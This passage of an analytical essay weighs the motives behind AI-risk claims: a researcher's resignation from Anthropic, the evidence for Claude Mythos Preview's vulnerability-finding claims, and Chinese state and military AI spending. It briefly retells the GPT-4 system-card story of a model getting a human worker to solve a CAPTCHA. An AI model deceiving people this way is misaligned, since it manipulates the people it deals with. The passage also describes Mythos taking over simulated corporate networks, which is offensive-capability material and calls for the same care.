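Giving up money is harder to explain as marketing. Economists call such an act a costly signal, because the speaker's financial loss is evidence of sincerity. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop*.

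Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, and a general belief that AI is immensely powerful might raise its value. He also gained an audience of more than 100 million people. But he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, which would be unlikely to help OpenAI's shareholders. On balance, his resignation is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote.

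What Coxon gave up is much weaker evidence that he is right than that he is sincere, since people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later, which is more a prediction than a report of something he saw.

Coxon is better placed to describe how people inside the companies talk. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear privately, the opposite of what one would expect if they were exaggerating to sell a product. He also thought that "excessive paranoia of China" sometimes helped the laboratories justify pushing ahead, so his testimony supports the critics of the China-race claim. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at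 more than 10 percent. Hubinger and Marks worked at the same company as Coxon, so their testimony adds less than that of two independent witnesses would.

### When the company holds the evidence

Motive matters most when the evidence is private. A company that holds the data can choose which parts to publish, and outsiders can't correct for the selection. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's training and failures, included a story in which the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has since retold it to large audiences. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that the card left out the testers' prompts and interventions, and suggests that frightening stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". Leaving out the prompts would be misleading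 whatever the motive, but a commercial motive is a good reason to look for such omissions.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that releasing it to the public would be too dangerous. It gave about 50 organizations access, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie took the decision as a sign of seriousness but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with 89 percent of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198, but it had not published a false-positive rate, meaning how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. If a model produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to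 sort through them.

Outside evaluators confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually capable. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found it more capable than earlier models. It solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges and took over an entire simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No human defenders were trying to stop it, so the test doesn't show how it would do against a well-guarded company. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos was better than its predecessors at rejecting false positives but sometimes rejected real flaws too, SecurityWeek reported.

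Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, partly answers the question about false alarms. It reports that reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 percent to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4 percent as high or critical. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the software company Echo noted that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample. About 21,000 other candidates had received no outside review. Of eight published flaws that Mythos had rated critical, only one kept that rating after independent scoring.

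Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity also doubted the company's figure for real flaws, because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings and maintainers had fixed only 202. That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because most of the 2,736 findings were still waiting for a fix, and the 245 withdrawn were about 9 percent of the total, close to the error rate Anthropic had reported. The withdrawn share could rise as maintainers work through the rest.

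Anyone who dismissed Mythos in April as pure marketing would have been wrong about its abilities, but its severity ratings put the number of serious flaws at nearly twice what the maintainers recognized. Schneier remained unconvinced after the May update, denying in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objecting that Anthropic was still asking people to trust it. Garrity's employer and Echo have a stake in this dispute because they sell security products, but that matters less because other people can check the ledger and the published ratings.

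Reports of software flaws are unusually easy to check because the code's maintainers can confirm or reject them, but nobody can do that for a forecast about superintelligence. Outsiders can still study present systems, as the independent evaluator METR did in August 2026 when it investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved.

### Interests on the other side

People who dismiss the danger also have interests. Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers need, so a pause in development would cost it a great deal. According to *Genius Makers*, a history of the field by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving suddenly into AI. Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for the website against SB 1047, invests in AI companies.

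A reassurance has a likelihood ratio, just as a warning does. If Huang would call AI harmless whether or not it was, his saying so does not change the 10 percent in the example.

The same reasoning applies to claims about Chinese AI competition. Alexandr Wang's defense contracts are a reason to check his figures for Chinese spending on AI, but not evidence that the figures are wrong. Other analysts can examine budgets, procurement notices and records of weapons, though some of these analysts also depend on defense money.

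## The evidence of Chinese state investment and military AI

The third reply to the critics relies on public Chinese records. Ministries announce their funds, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertises for suppliers, so anyone can check part of Alexandr Wang's claim that China was outspending the United States on AI. Officials may exaggerate the size of a fund, but they write tender notices to find suppliers, not to frighten American voters.

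Speeches about competition with China often conflate four claims: that China invests in AI, that its military uses AI, that it is racing to build superintelligence, and that the United States should therefore loosen its safety rules. The records support the claims about investment and military use, but they are much weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence. The case for looser rules also depends on premises that evidence of Chinese spending cannot establish.

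### Funds, plans and money spent

Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, reported that China's industry and finance ministries had created a fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion. Eighteen months later, the industry ministry said the fund had invested in a batch of projects, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). The fund has therefore invested some of its money, but its size shows only how much it can invest, not how much it has spent. A ministry official also put the size of China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure state support.

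Much larger sums go to semiconductors. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* lists three rounds of a state chip fund known as the Big Fund: 138.7 billion yuan at first, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion, or $47.5 billion, in 2024. Beijing intended the 2024 round partly to increase production of AI chips, but the fund also supports makers of memory, equipment and materials. AI also accounts for only part of the 2025 science and technology budget, which China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* puts at 1.24 trillion yuan.

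Provinces and cities add their own money. Each national five-year plan prompts many local plans and targets, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created to study how trade with China affects national security. City News Service's *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds* (2026) reported that Shanghai has promised AI companies another 1 billion yuan a year for five years.

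Other local figures are harder to interpret. Guangzhou launched a 20-billion-yuan AI fund, but the city and its districts will supply at most 40 percent and hope that private investors will supply the rest, according to Yicai's *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*. *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金* (姚, 2026) describes a 22-billion-yuan fund in Beijing that will run for 15 years and invest in advanced industries generally. Wuhan's new 1-billion-yuan AI fund gets some of its capital from a provincial fund for humanoid robots, so adding the two together would count that capital twice.

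The largest figure comes from a plan by China's industry ministry to reach 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), with $532 billion of investment over five years, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). Companies will probably pay for a good part of this investment. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. In June 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan, nearly as much as the national AI fund.

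*Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, cites Stanford University's AI Index for the finding that American investment in AI is 23 times China's. The index tracks private money, so it leaves out most Chinese state funds. Even so, Wang's claim that China was spending three times as much as the United States could probably hold only for government spending. Adding up Chinese funds would not show whether it does, because the totals mix different years, different industries, and public and private capital.

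Who directs the investment may matter more than the total. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison with the United States, says the Chinese state steers investment in infrastructure and research, partly through the companies it owns. Beijing can push money toward a weak point such as chips even when investors would rather put it elsewhere.

### What the Chinese military asks for

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization as a move from machinery to information networks and then to "intelligentization", meaning the use of AI and related technologies in war. State-owned defense companies have struggled to develop these technologies, so Beijing has relied on military-civil fusion, its policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military modernization.

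Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has used the PLA's procurement documents to study the results. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined contracts the PLA had awarded. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined its requests for proposals, in which a unit describes what it wants and invites bids.

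| | Contracts awarded | Requests for proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Study published | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| Documents, 2023–2024 | 2,857 | more than 9,000 |
| Money | $535.5 million across the 2,090 with stated values | mostly small budgets |
| Typical contents | drones, language and vision models, data systems | decision support, targeting, surveillance, cyber operations |
| Left out | classified contracts and some from early 2023 | classified requests |

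The contracts averaged about $256,000. McFaul and colleagues compared only the last eight months of each year because some contracts from January to April 2023 are missing. The number awarded rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of about 20 percent, although the study reports 16 percent. Their total value rose by 12.5 percent.

Civilian suppliers won many of the contracts. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. These firms won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions. Some of these firms almost certainly have ties to the state that they don't disclose. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were older defense groups, which were state-owned companies or research institutions linked to the defense sector.

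The requests for proposals show more clearly what the PLA wants AI to do. One unit asked for a system that could control more than 80 airborne craft at once across more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict social unrest from news and social media, to help torpedoes home in on their targets, or to produce deepfakes from a library of faces and voices. Many requests concerned finding ships and submarines. Probasco and colleagues interpret these as an attempt to offset American naval strength, the subject of a chapter in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). They add that decision-support software appeals to the PLA partly because the PLA doubts its own officers' judgment.

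The researchers counted generously, defining AI-related work to include virtual reality, robotics and data collection. They kept some requests about satellites even though they could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. They also assumed that projects such as mapping the ocean had a military or security purpose, though these could equally serve research or safe navigation. The requests are no longer online and the study does not cite individual ones, so outsiders can't easily check the examples, although the researchers invite questions about them.

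More recent documents name particular products. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, cites a unit in Anhui province that wanted a cyber training range connected to DeepSeek's model and capable of "intelligent attack". A PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy freely. That request is tiny compared with the 160,000 chips in DeepSeek's reported plan, but McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

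In November 2026, two House committees presented further evidence that PLA units had sought servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had also visited the headquarters of Zhipu, another AI developer, several times. Outsiders don't know what they discussed. Some of the military's uses of AI were noncombat, including writing medical records.

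### From requests to working systems

A request for proposals shows what a unit wants, and a contract shows that a supplier agreed to provide it, but neither shows that the product worked. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of this technology the PLA has adopted. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and many projects had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that units were experimenting.

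The sums are also a tiny share of military spending. If China spends $300 billion a year on its armed forces, a round number for illustration, the $535.5 million in stated contract values is about 0.09 percent of two years' spending. The true share must be higher, because 767 of the published contracts had no stated value and the classified ones are missing. But even if the missing contracts were worth ten times as much as the rest, AI would account for less than 1 percent.

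But cost is a poor guide to military importance. A PLA unit can run DeepSeek's model without paying for its development, and software that reliably found American submarines would be worth far more than its price. China's total military spending is also uncertain, with the Pentagon estimating $304 billion to $377 billion for 2024, against an announced budget of $231 billion. A Washington consultancy said in December 2026 that China now spends more than the United States on military equipment, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

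The Pentagon's estimate comes from the Department of War's latest annual assessment for Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, published in December 2025. The report describes Chinese military AI in more restrained terms than much of the talk in Washington. Exhibitors at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow advertised drone swarms and a fighter that could direct unmanned aircraft, but the Pentagon judged the AI in these systems "aspirational" or "modest". Unmanned systems that supposedly used AI for navigation generally still needed people to program fixed targets or steer them remotely.

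It also describes AI that Chinese operators have used. State-linked hackers used it to scout networks and to help trick people into giving up information. Spamouflage, an online influence campaign linked to China's Ministry of Public Security, almost certainly spread AI-generated content, and its accounts promoted a deepfake video of the Philippine president. These are the clearest examples of AI in use, but they involve deception and hacking more than weapons, and the Ministry of Public Security is not part of the PLA.

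In an earlier review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, CSET found Chinese defense experts describing technical obstacles to using AI in war. Some of what they described is now out of date. The Pentagon says that Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones during 2024, and PLA units can now ask for a capable commercial model instead of waiting for a defense company to build one.

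The PLA faces other obstacles to using AI. Chinese developers still had limited access to the best AI chips in 2024, and the PLA was still working out its doctrine for AI-enabled war. Many of its procurement requests exclude companies less than three years old, which keeps out some of the start-ups that military-civil fusion is meant to attract.

### The interests of the analysts

The Pentagon asks Congress for money to counter China, so it has a reason to make the PLA look formidable. In 2025 it also had a reason to sound calm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the Pentagon's assessment departed from the tone of recent editions and highlighted President Trump's efforts to stabilize relations with Beijing. The assessment's preface describes those relations as the strongest in many years, while its summary warns that the American homeland is increasingly vulnerable. The remark about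 "modest" AI is useful because an agency seeking money for an AI contest would gain little by making it.

The Pentagon is also experimenting with AI. The month it published the assessment, it gave its staff access to Google's Gemini and announced that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, would follow, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*. The Chinese military's experiments with chatbots are therefore similar to the Pentagon's, and are a reason for concern only if one already worries about the Chinese military.

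Two of the CSET researchers, Bresnick and McFaul, hold fellowships named after Andrew W. Marshall, a longtime Pentagon strategist. Their findings of small budgets and absent weapons systems are not what a hawkish patron would want, and they state the limits of their data plainly. But their April 2026 article, published two days before a House committee was due to discuss chip restrictions, goes further than their evidence. They conclude that the research "leaves little doubt" that the PLA is quickly developing and deploying military AI, though they concede in the same article that procurement documents can't support comprehensive claims about adoption.

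Defense-minded funders also pay for work on Chinese weaknesses. The Smith Richardson Foundation supported *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle. Its last chapter is about exploiting the PLA's weaknesses.

### Whether China is racing to build superintelligence

The case that China is in this race starts with its stated plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) observes that this plan comes up in almost every congressional briefing on the subject. The Pentagon describes a "whole-of-nation drive" for leadership in science and technology, and Chinese planners believe that a series of technological revolutions could let their country overtake more advanced ones. The national fund, the chip program and the planned data centers would all help a government that wanted superintelligence, and a government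 pursuing it in secret would not publicly seek suppliers for that purpose.

All of this would also make sense if Beijing only wanted AI in its factories, hospitals and army, so the spending is fairly weak evidence that it wants more than that. A concerted move to centralize computing power would be stronger evidence, but Transformer reported none.

The evidence on the other side is more specific. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to spread AI through the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue the same. The USCC, which is not known for leniency toward Beijing, describes a similar strategy in *Two Loops* (2026). Chinese developers release models that anyone can download, factories and robots use them, and the resulting data may give China advantages that American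 companies can't easily copy, even if American models remain better. McFaul and Bresnick, who favor tighter chip controls, write that, as far as they know, China's most capable models are built by commercial laboratories rather than the government.

On the public evidence, China is competing for leadership in AI, but its government is probably not racing to build superintelligence. That could change faster than a five-year plan suggests. Data centers built for industry can also train frontier models, and under military-civil fusion, the state can call on private laboratories if its leaders decide that superintelligence is close.

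### What would justify looser safety rules

Even if China were racing to develop AI, the United States would have reason to loosen its safety rules only if those rules slowed American developers significantly, the lost time affected the balance of power, and the danger of falling behind exceeded the danger the rules were meant to reduce. The best argument for loosening them concerns Taiwan. The Pentagon believes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over the island by the end of 2027, and if AI could decide such a war, even a few months' delay might be harmful.

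CSET's findings fit this argument badly. Probasco and colleagues point out that American companies' lead in the most advanced models does not mean that the American military will use AI better than the PLA. An army can fall behind because it buys slowly, trains poorly or distrusts its tools, and weaker safety tests at an AI laboratory would not fix these problems. American advances can also help China. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defense work. A hurried American developer with weak controls might therefore speed up the PLA's progress too.

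CSET's recommendations include keeping export controls on advanced chips, investing in ways to hide from Chinese sensors, and reforming Pentagon purchasing. Probasco and colleagues also want the United States to talk to China about the responsible use of decision-support systems, because officers who rely on them too heavily could misread a crisis and escalate it. They think a binding agreement is unlikely but hope talks could produce shared norms. A person can accept all their findings about the PLA and still want strict domestic safety rules.

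### How talk of a race could start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that a false story about a race could become true. This can happen through a familiar mechanism, even if neither government lies or wants a race. American officials say that China is racing and restrict its access to chips. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants to hold their country back, so they spend more on chips and data centers. Americans then cite that spending as proof of the race.

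Some of these steps have already happened. The Pentagon says Beijing sees a bipartisan consensus in Washington to contain China's rise, and that Chinese officials condemned export controls as an attempt to suppress their country's development. ChinaTalk reports that American attempts to curb China's industry led the Chinese government to spend faster. According to Hart, the controls have also made Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when licenses are available, which gives Huawei and other domestic suppliers a larger market.

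American rhetoric did not create China's AI ambitions. China published its plan for world leadership in AI in 2017, before most of the current export controls. ChinaTalk links later rounds of the Big Fund to the shock of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, and to the release of ChatGPT. Foreign breakthroughs can apparently prompt Chinese spending even without American rhetoric.

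The mechanism is more worrying for superintelligence, because Beijing does not yet seem to have made it a national goal. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is about to build a decisive weapon, they may decide they need one too. Export controls could then delay China's progress while giving its leaders another reason to join the race, and CSET's case for chip controls should account for that risk.
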